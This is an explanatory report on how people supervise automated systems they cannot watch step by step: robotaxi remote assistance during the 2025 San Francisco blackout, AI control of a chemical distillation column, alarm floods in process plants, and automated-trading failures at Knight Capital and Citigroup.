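Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it each time. The operator can attend to other machines during one machine's neglect time, so the number one person can look after is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the original machine. Suppose a car needs half a minute of help once an hour. Its neglect time is 59.5 minutes, so one person could look after 59.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 120 cars.

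That is an upper limit because it assumes that requests arrive neatly one after another. Interaction time also has to include the time a helper needs to understand the situation. Waymo's helpers take requests from a shared pool, so the street on the screen is usually new to them.

When many helpers share a queue, they can keep up only if

requests per minute × minutes per request < number of helpers

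The left side is the average number of helpers the requests would keep busy. If it is higher than the number on duty, requests arrive faster than helpers can answer them. The example below uses Waymo's 3,000 cars and 70 agents. The request rates and the half-minute per request are invented, and all the cars are assumed to be on the road.

| | Ordinary hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Cars sending 1 request an hour | 3,000 | 2,000 |
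| Cars sending 7 requests an hour | 0 | 1,000 |
| Requests per minute | 50 | 150 |
| Agents needed at half a minute each | 25 | 75 |
| Requests that 70 agents can answer per minute | 140 | 140 |

In the ordinary hour, 45 of the 70 agents are free at any moment, so the company might seem overstaffed. In the blackout, two-thirds of the fleet behaves as usual, yet the backlog grows by ten requests a minute for as long as requests keep arriving at the same rate. In a real fleet, the backlog would level off at roughly 100 cars in this example, because cars waiting for help are standing still, possibly in a junction, and don't send second requests.

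The number of agents needed also depends on how long each answer takes. If the blackout made scenes harder to read and each request took a minute to answer, the fleet would need 150 agents.

Pooling remote helpers keeps waits short when requests arrive at random. If one helper works alone on half-minute requests and is busy 80% of the time, standard queueing theory puts the average wait at two minutes. In a pool of 70 helpers who are equally busy, the average wait is well under a second because somebody is nearly always free. A company can therefore staff for average demand plus a modest reserve. But this calculation assumes that each car's requests are independent of the others'. A large pool loses this advantage when a power cut, flood or faulty software update affects many cars at once.

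### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also sent a helper a request to confirm that the car could go. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the outage, that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

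Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were already dark at noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for about five hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to rise well above the usual volume, and helpers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park the cars or return them to their depots, some of which had also lost power.

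Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Several accounts misreported these stops as "over 1,500 robotaxis", but only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing them by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, including some that had parked out of the way of traffic.

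At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

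The failure occurred because the cars ran the same software, met the same unusual condition in the same part of the city, and sent the same question within a short time. The ratio of helpers to cars doesn't explain it. Waymo has not published how many helpers were on duty that evening, but if there were about 70, as in February, and they had served only the cars in the blackout area, each would have had at most 12 cars, which is a small number by the standards of the fan-out formula.

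The delays may also have caused further delays. A car waiting in a junction holds up other vehicles, including other robotaxis, and the resulting jam is another unusual scene that may prompt new requests. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, and pointed out that staff might have to free particular cars first. A queue that treats each car separately can't prioritise them this way. Before Waymo had explained the backlog, he also speculated that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone.

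Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. The timeline supports his argument, since Waymo had five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, then took almost another hour to stop the service. Stopping late is a problem because the cars still have to cross dark junctions to get home.

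Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives also described more training for hotline staff, a system for prioritizing problems, and better staffing for major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that they would not say how many people they had added. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the helpers' location had played no part in the failure and that the company could add more helpers as demand rose.

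Reducing requests is probably the most effective of these changes. In the invented example, cutting the affected cars' requests from seven an hour to two would reduce the number of agents needed from 75 to about 33, a difference that would be hard to cover by calling in extra staff at short notice. But people would also check fewer crossings, and a mistaken regional setting could affect every car in the area rather than the one car affected by a helper's mistake. How much this reduces safety depends on how often helpers used to refuse permission at dark signals, which Waymo's accounts of the outage don't include.

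A company can also reduce the number of cars on the road when its helpers are overloaded. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its helpers' workload in real time and will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more helpers or move requests to another centre if necessary. The company can then act before a backlog forms, provided that the cars it withdraws can park without help.

### Rules since the outage

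Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote operation, and states have acted before the federal government.

California's Senate Bill 1246 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the law requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once. If a fleet-wide failure could obstruct traffic or emergency services, the company must immediately give the affected cities the locations of its vehicles, and send technicians to any vehicles it can't recover remotely.

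The digest sets no minimum number of helpers, although an earlier text required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio does not account for how often vehicles request help. The fan-out formula supports this objection. One worker for every three vehicles would mean 1,000 people for Waymo's fleet, over 13 times as many as the hypothetical blackout required. A rule based on request rates would fit better, but regulators would need the figures that all seven companies withheld from Markey. The digest does not list those figures among the data that companies must report every quarter.

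Lawmakers also narrowed the bill's requirements for staff. The version that passed the state Senate covered remote assistants, according to the office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author. In the final version, only "remote drivers" must work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Waymo's agents in the Philippines give advice and don't drive, so this requirement would not seem to affect them.

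Other rules deal with the consequences of a stranded car. California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). An earlier California law, due to apply from July 2026, requires companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reported that Texas is introducing licences and mandatory emergency response plans for driverless fleets. These rules give companies a reason to keep enough helpers available but let them decide how many.

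A bill in Washington, DC, would let the city's regulator set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. Rogers (2026) describes this version of the bill, revised that November, in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. A regulator that can change the ratio could start with a strict one and relax it for companies that prove their cars rarely need help, which would give companies a reason to disclose how often their cars request it.

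## How are factories and process plants run from afar?

Refineries, chemical works and other process plants run under supervisory control. Automatic controllers adjust the valves, pumps and heaters, and a few operators oversee them from a control room that may be beside the plant or hundreds of kilometres away. Either way, the controllers are normally on site, as is the equipment that shuts the plant down in an emergency. If the connection fails, distant operators can no longer see the plant, but the controllers keep running it.

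### From the valve to the business network

Engineers usually describe plant control with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels. Suppose a tank has to stay half full. At level 0, a gauge measures the liquid and a motorised valve lets more in. At level 1, a local controller compares the measurement with the target and moves the valve. Level 2 contains the operators' screens and the software, often a distributed control system (DCS), that coordinates one part of the plant. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business systems.

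Many local controllers use a method called PID control, which dates from 1922:

valve position = a × error + b × accumulated error + c × rate of change of error

The error is the gap between the target and the measurement, and engineers tune a, b and c for each controller. The current error produces an immediate correction, and correcting for the accumulated error gradually removes a small gap that persists. The rate of change limits the valve's movement when the level is already returning quickly. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond, and uses those predictions to set the targets for PID controllers.

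The following table shows where factories and process plants can use AI. It draws on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supply data for training models |
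| 1: local control | Programmable controllers | Small pre-trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2: one process or line | Operators' screens, DCS | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: whole site | Production software, historian | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5: business | Company networks | Language models and AI agents streamline office work, and other models analyse plant and business data together |

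These examples include both established and potential uses, so they don't show how common each use is. Typically, predictive models work close to the process and language models work in the business systems, sometimes with data copied from the plant. An AI agent in the business systems might draft a maintenance order, but it wouldn't need to open a valve.

CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. It also recommends sending data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the plant, which an attacker could also use. This separation is becoming harder to maintain because some suppliers now build AI into plant equipment, and that AI may need an internet connection. CISA therefore wants plant owners to demand details of these features in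 their contracts, along with the ability to switch them off.

### Why the shutdown system is separate

Ordinary control keeps a plant within its normal limits, and a protection system acts when the plant exceeds its safe limits. Its trips put equipment into a safe state, for example by cutting off the fuel to a furnace, and its interlocks block actions that could start an accident. In *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises plants to make protection sufficiently independent of control. This can mean separate sensors, wiring and power supplies, or even equipment from a different manufacturer.

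HSE typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action 1 time in 10 when safety depends on it. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to 1 in 100. Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without intervention, the operator misses 1 case in 10, and an automatic cut-off fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. But if the operator and the cut-off rely on the same gauge, and it is stuck on 1 in 50 occasions, the tank overflows about once in 50 years. Better training would barely change that figure. At Buncefield, all the alarms that relied on the stuck gauge failed.

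Separate protection also makes it possible to try AI in ordinary control, because a trip with its own sensor works even if the AI is wrong about the situation. A poor controller still makes accidents more likely, because the protection has to act more often. If an AI brought the tank close to overflowing ten times a year instead of once, the overflow rate with independent protection would rise from once in 1,000 years to once in 100.

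### An AI controller on a distillation column

Since 2022, AI has directly controlled part of a chemical plant at Yokkaichi in Japan. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The chemical company JSR owned the plant during the first test, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since April 2022.

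Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow could suddenly cool the equipment and upset the balance. The plant's engineers had tried to automate the job with conventional control and failed.

The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a control algorithm that uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and learns which actions earn high scores. Trial and error on a real column could ruin the product or cause an accident, so the controller learned on a simulator of the plant.

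According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then compared the controller's choices with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then with live data. They also asked if experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that, for six months, operators reviewed the recommended valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The article covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

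The AI moved the valves itself only after that. Fixed rules limited what it could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could stop it and switch back to the conventional system. Sakura's principle was that the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody took over manually, and all the product met its specification. Officially, operators only had to monitor, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalled several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of.

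Those calls show why it is hard to oversee a controller that may be better than its overseers. When the AI moves a valve in an unfamiliar way, operators cannot tell at first from the screen whether it has found a better method or gone wrong. These operators had time to ask because they were used to a process that needed adjusting every 15 minutes. In a faster process, a phone call could use up the time available to intervene, so operators need clear authority to stop the AI first and explain afterwards.

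The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller. By then, the controller had operated through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. According to Sakura, it has run for more than four years without problems related to the model. It keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level, and the staff would like to get that within 2%.

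The companies also report that steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. A saving is plausible, since staff say the AI can operate both valves at once, which a person cannot do. But the companies haven't published the amounts of steam or a comparison with a similar column.

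The safety record is encouraging but short. A controller that fails once every 16 months on average would still have a 5% chance of running for four years without a failure. The case for safety therefore depends more on the fixed limits and the separate protection than on the record so far.

### Taking back control

CISA urges caution with AI that acts directly on a process, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when the process crosses a safety threshold. A person could also be required to step in when a second sensor disagrees with the one the AI is using.

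Changes to the plant can also cause model drift, but the evidence from Yokkaichi is unclear. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant during a shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's later interviews, a new, more stable version of the model went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. The old model might have worked on the modified plant, but because it was replaced, the following year of operation is only weak evidence that it would have.

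CISA recommends deciding in advance how far an AI's performance may fall before the plant reverts to non-AI control. This is hard at Yokkaichi because no conventional automation could manage the two valves, so operators would have to adjust them by hand again, nearly 100 times a day. In 2021 operators had constant practice at this, but anyone who joined after the AI took over may have had almost none. CISA warns that staff can lose manual skills in this way and lack them when the AI fails. One remedy would be to run the column by hand for an occasional shift, though this would use more steam.

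Operators can trust an AI too much as well as too little. The operators who once phoned for permission to stop the AI now feel comfortable with it, and a member of staff told Yokogawa that its reliability was "100%". People who believe that have little reason to check its outputs. CISA advises teaching operators to compare AI outputs with other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. Operators in a distant control room can't hear a failing pump or feel it vibrate, so they need additional instruments to make that comparison.

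### What alarms are for

An alarm should signal a problem that the operator has to act on. Guidance from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws on industry standards and describes a typical alarm as one that goes off when a measurement approaches an undesirable or unsafe value. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* notes that the operator then needs enough time to respond before the situation gets worse. If no response is needed, a log entry is better than an alarm.

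The usual limits on alarm rates come from two publications, the EEMUA 191 guideline and the American standard ISA-18.2. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the EEMUA targets for normal running and for the period after an upset. The automation supplier Emerson reports that both publications give 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over a long period. The table converts these limits to a common unit and compares them with two real cases.

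| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Target for normal running | No more than 1 on average |
| Long-term maximum | 2 |
| Target for the first ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 |
| Alarm flood begins | More than 10 |
| Alarm flood ends | Fewer than 5 |
| Esso plant, average over one 12-hour shift | 118 |
| Milford Haven refinery, last 11 minutes | 250 |

Emerson says the recommended limits are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them. They are useful rules of thumb rather than measured limits of human attention. An average can also hide a burst of alarms, because 12 alarms in an hour may be manageable if spread out but not if they all arrive in the same minute.

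Esso's investigators counted 8,500 alarms in the 12-hour shift shown in the table. Operators at that plant usually dealt with at least three or four hundred a day, more than twice the target for normal running, which works out at 144 a day. People who hear mostly unimportant alarms all day learn to silence them without investigating.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up and flooded into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. An outlet pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded some five hours after the trouble began.

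HSE's investigation found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, work out its cause and respond in that time. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

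The operators had a better chance to prevent the explosion in the hours before the flood of alarms. Liquid was flowing into the vessel but not out, and a display comparing the two flows could have revealed this even though the valve's indicator was wrong. But HSE found that the screens did not give the operators the overview they needed. People who run a plant from afar depend even more on such an overview because they can't easily send a colleague to look at a valve.

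### Can AI make alarms manageable?

Plants can reduce alarms considerably without AI, using techniques that HSE describes. Software can require a measurement to move clearly back inside its limit before the alarm resets, so that a reading hovering near the limit doesn't set it off repeatedly. It can also hide a "high" alarm once the more serious "very high" alarm has sounded, and silence alarms from equipment out of service. Operators can temporarily set aside a nuisance alarm, provided something ensures it comes back when it matters.

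AI might go further by learning which alarms tend to follow from a single cause and showing operators the cause first. It is still unclear whether this helps operators in practice. A test on recorded alarm floods can show that the software sorts alarms correctly, but not that people respond sooner or make fewer mistakes. Testing that would require crews to handle the same simulated upsets with and without the software, including some in which it hides an important alarm. The number of alarms removed is a poor measure of success. At Milford Haven, a filter that removed 90% of alarms would still have left about 25 every ten minutes, well above the threshold for a flood.

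AI can also add alarms. CISA lists alarm errors among the risks of AI in plants because they distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime. It advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, since an accuracy rate alone can hide how many alarms are false. Suppose an AI checks 500 pumps once a day, detects 90% of faults, and gives a false alarm on 1% of its checks of healthy pumps. If one pump develops a fault every ten days, the AI produces about 50 false alarms for each real fault. Operators who investigated every alarm would find nothing wrong about 98% of the time and would probably soon stop investigating.

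### Remote control rooms and automated drilling

Alarm overload remains a problem three decades after Milford Haven. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme et al., 2025), citing the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, reports that serious deficiencies persist in how control rooms and drillers' cabins handle alarms. The CRIOP method is used to check whether a control room can cope with normal operation and emergencies. It combines checklists for the room's design with scenarios that operators, designers and managers work through together. The scenarios are meant to reveal how people actually work, which may differ from what the designers imagined.

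The 2025 edition adds experience from operating facilities remotely, controlling several from one room, and using AI. Johnsen and colleagues report its use at Neptun Deep, a remotely operated gas platform in the Black Sea. They also warn that older plants accumulate outdated designs and small systems that were never properly integrated. A company that moves such a plant's control room can redesign the alarms at the same time. If it copies the old alarm list onto new screens, the operators will face the same floods of alarms and be less able to check what is happening on site.

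Drilling allows even less delay. Drillers pump heavy fluid into a well to control its pressure. Too little pressure can let oil or gas enter the well, and too much can crack the surrounding rock. Much of what happens underground can't be measured directly, so automated drilling systems have to act on uncertain estimates.

In 2026 Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator, presented research on this problem by Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the research institute NORCE. The work is based on three hypothetical scenarios rather than on inspections or accidents. In the first, a drilling system makes decisions from uncertain data, and the driller can't see enough of its reasoning to intervene in time. In the second, an operator supervises software that controls the pressure in the well, but loses situation awareness because the screen doesn't adequately show the basis for the software's decisions.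 In the third, people use planning tools built on language models and act on errors in the plans because they don't understand the model's limitations.

Mihai proposes Safe Mode Management to handle a sudden loss of automatic control in drilling. An abrupt shutdown can be dangerous because stopping the pumps changes the pressure in the well. Handing everything to the driller at once is also risky, since the driller may not yet know what has gone wrong. The system therefore enters a temporary safe state first, which gives the driller time to understand the situation before taking over. This works only if the safe state lasts longer than the driller needs and the software can detect its own problems.

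Software may not recognise a problem if its own data are wrong. Mihai expects drilling to combine more systems from different suppliers, which may assess the same situation differently because they use different data and models. Such a disagreement could serve as a warning if software detected it and showed it to the driller. The driller would still have to decide which system to believe, so the display needs to include the measurements behind each assessment.

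## How do people supervise trading that is faster than they are?

Automated trading leaves people even less time to intervene than automated drilling does. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. People who supervise such trading set limits beforehand, watch the combined effect of many orders, and use a kill switch when something goes wrong.

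### The path of an order

Suppose an investment fund wants to sell 500,000 shares in one company. The decision comes from a strategy, which may be a person's judgement or a program. An order management system records the order and runs pre-trade checks on its price and size. An execution algorithm then divides this "parent order" into many small "child orders", because offering all the shares at once would push the price down. A common method, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), spreads the child orders over the day in line with expected trading volume. A router sends each one to an exchange, where computers match it with a buy order. The firm's screens then show the completed trades as positions, which are the number of shares in each company that the firm owns or owes.

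A person can reasonably approve the parent order, but the child orders follow too quickly for anyone to approve each one. Some firms ask a trader to authorise orders before they are sent. According to guidance from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, this still counts as algorithmic trading if software chose the price, timing or quantity (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). That is sensible, because a trader who approves a program's numbers may not have checked any of them.

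EU rules require five kinds of pre-trade check. Price collars reject orders priced too far from the market. Other checks cap the value of an order, the number of shares in it, and the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. A throttle switches off a strategy that has repeated itself too many times. Each check can be a hard block, which stops an order, or a soft block, which is a warning the trader can dismiss.

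### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Investors were already nervous about European government debt. The CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that major indices were down over 4% before they fell another 5–6% within minutes.

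At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect its shares against further losses. The contracts were worth over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported that the company's trader chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. The trader could instead have negotiated a single block sale, given the job to a broker or managed the sale personally.

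High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales along with other buyers. Trading volume rose, and the algorithm responded by selling more, CNNMoney (2010) reported. But volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. The fast traders soon resold their contracts, often to each other, and every resale added to the volume that the algorithm was following. A simplified formula shows the effect:

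volume this minute = ordinary volume + 0.09 × last minute's volume × number of times each contract changes hands

If each contract that the algorithm sells changes hands once, total volume settles about 10% above its ordinary level. If each changes hands five times, volume settles 82% above that level, and the algorithm sells about 65% faster than in the first case, even though no lasting buyer has appeared. With twelve changes of hands, volume keeps growing until the algorithm runs out of contracts to sell. These numbers of resales are invented, but they show why a speed limit based on volume can fail just when a market is under stress.

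Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, described in his statement *Crash Cart* how the shock spread. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, moved to other venues, and the disruption was widespread within minutes. Many firms' systems also automatically stopped trading so that staff could check whether the prices were real. This protected each firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else.

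At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, but most were back near their earlier prices by about 3 pm. Nobody can assess a market in five seconds, so the pause probably worked by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and giving orders from new buyers time to arrive.

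Chilton saw no single culprit. US authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, over large orders he placed but intended to cancel, and experts still dispute how much he contributed. Whatever the other causes, the mutual fund company's trader could have set a minimum price before starting the algorithm, which would then have stopped selling when the price fell to that level.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

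Knight's disaster began with code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, in 2003, but had left on its servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the code as a function called Power Peg in Knight's order router. In 2005, staff moved the counter that showed when Power Peg had completed a parent order, and did not retest the function.

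In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.

The first warnings came at 8:01 am on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. By the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

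When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for customers' parent orders that it had already filled, because the old code no longer counted completed trades. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. As a result, 212 parent orders led to trades in more than 397 million shares.

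Senior staff at Knight saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened. Large positions were building up in an account that the firm used partly for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, so the people watching it had to know the figure. The screen also produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

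Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Power Peg then started on those servers as well, and the problem got worse.

Undoing the latest change is a natural response to a software fault, but Knight's staff were guessing that it would help, and they tried it while the router was still trading with real money. If they had first disconnected the router from the market, a wrong guess would have cost nothing. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The operators at Yokkaichi who telephoned before stopping their AI had a similar problem with a much slower process.

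After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about one second. An automatic stop linked to that limit could have acted almost at once, but the people watching the screen first had to remember the limit, find the cause and agree on what to do.

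### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup in London, the router worked as designed, but a person made a mistake. On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool traders could use to work out a basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade directly into the order management system. The following times come from the *Final Notice* (2024), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explained why it fined the firm.

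| Time | What the trader saw and did | What happened elsewhere in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | Was preparing the basket | The desk that monitored internal trades handed over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | Entered 58 million as a quantity, not a dollar value | Nobody else could see the mistake yet |
| 08:56 | Dismissed the soft warnings and confirmed the sale | Hard blocks stopped 58 of the 349 orders |
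| 08:56:40 | Did not yet know of the error | Within six seconds, 284 alerts about large orders appeared on the covering desk's monitoring tool |
| 09:07 | Noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen | The covering desk did not link the falling market to Citigroup's own orders |
| 09:10:30 | Cancelled the basket after several attempts | A senior manager later told the covering desk |
| 09:31 | Had already stopped the sale | A risk team emailed the covering desk about the alerts |

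The trader had asked for 58 million units of an index priced at about $7,684, which came to $444 billion. The trader checked the value before continuing, but in a field that relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This was the number the trader expected, apart from the minus sign, which would not have looked odd on a sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

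A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down. By then, hard blocks had removed $248 billion of the basket. The trader clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the value of the rest as about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times the intended sale.

Seven more orders failed because of missing data and closed markets, which left $189 billion. The VWAP algorithm began selling this in small pieces to spread it over the day. Meanwhile, other controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion.

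As the orders went through, the covering desk called colleagues and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. It normally monitored external clients' orders and did not watch for suspensions on internal desks. The independent risk team had even less information because its system had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms.

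The trader found the error at 09:07 because the risk screen showed a position of the wrong size and direction. It should have shown that the firm stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares, but it showed a rapidly growing exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction. Cancelling took another three and a half minutes, which is a long time for an emergency control.

Before the cancellation, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries, less than 1% of the $189 billion, at an average of about $100 million a minute. It lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The trader had time to notice because VWAP sold on a slow schedule. A program designed to sell immediately could have done far more damage in the same 14 minutes.

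### Why the soft blocks failed

The order management system had several checks that could have caught the mistake:

| What the check measured | Type | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | Hard | $2 billion | Stopped some orders |
| Shares in one order | Hard | 200 million | Stopped some orders |
| Value of one order | Soft | $50 million | Trader dismissed it |
| Order compared with the share's average daily trading | Soft | 30% | Trader dismissed it |
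| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million | Displayed no value; trader dismissed it |
| Value of the whole basket | Hard | $4 billion in New York | London had no such block |

A soft block works only if the person who made the mistake recognises it. The trader had just seen what looked like the right value, so had no reason to expect trouble. The most useful warning, about the basket's total value, showed only that the value could not be found for lack of market data. Missing data therefore weakened both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up, much as a single stuck gauge disabled several alarms at Buncefield.

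The number of warnings should still have raised suspicion. The intended basket would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, far below the $50 million threshold for a single order, so a correct entry should have produced few or no warnings. But the pop-up put all 711 warnings in one list, which took 40 screens to read in full, and let the trader dismiss them with one click. A single line showing the basket's total value and the usual size of the trader's baskets would have been more useful.

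A hard block on the size of the whole basket would have cancelled all $444 billion of it, whatever the trader believed. The FCA calls this the primary control against such errors. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and the basket was 111 times that desk's limit. The $2 billion limit on each order was a poor substitute because the basket was split into 349 orders averaging only $1.3 billion, so most of them passed.

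Hard blocks permit any error below the limit. With a $4 billion limit, the trader could still have sold 60 times the intended amount. A much lower limit would catch more mistakes but also stop large legitimate trades, and staff who often have to ask for exceptions will press for a higher limit. Firms therefore need soft blocks for unusual orders and hard blocks for orders that nobody on that desk should send.

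ESMA recommends that soft blocks require the trader to take an action, such as re-entering the order's details. This could help, but a trader who retypes 58 million in the same wrong field repeats the mistake. A safer check would have the trader type the total value in dollars and the software compare it with the order.

Limits also go out of date. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days and added a $4 billion hard block for baskets in London.

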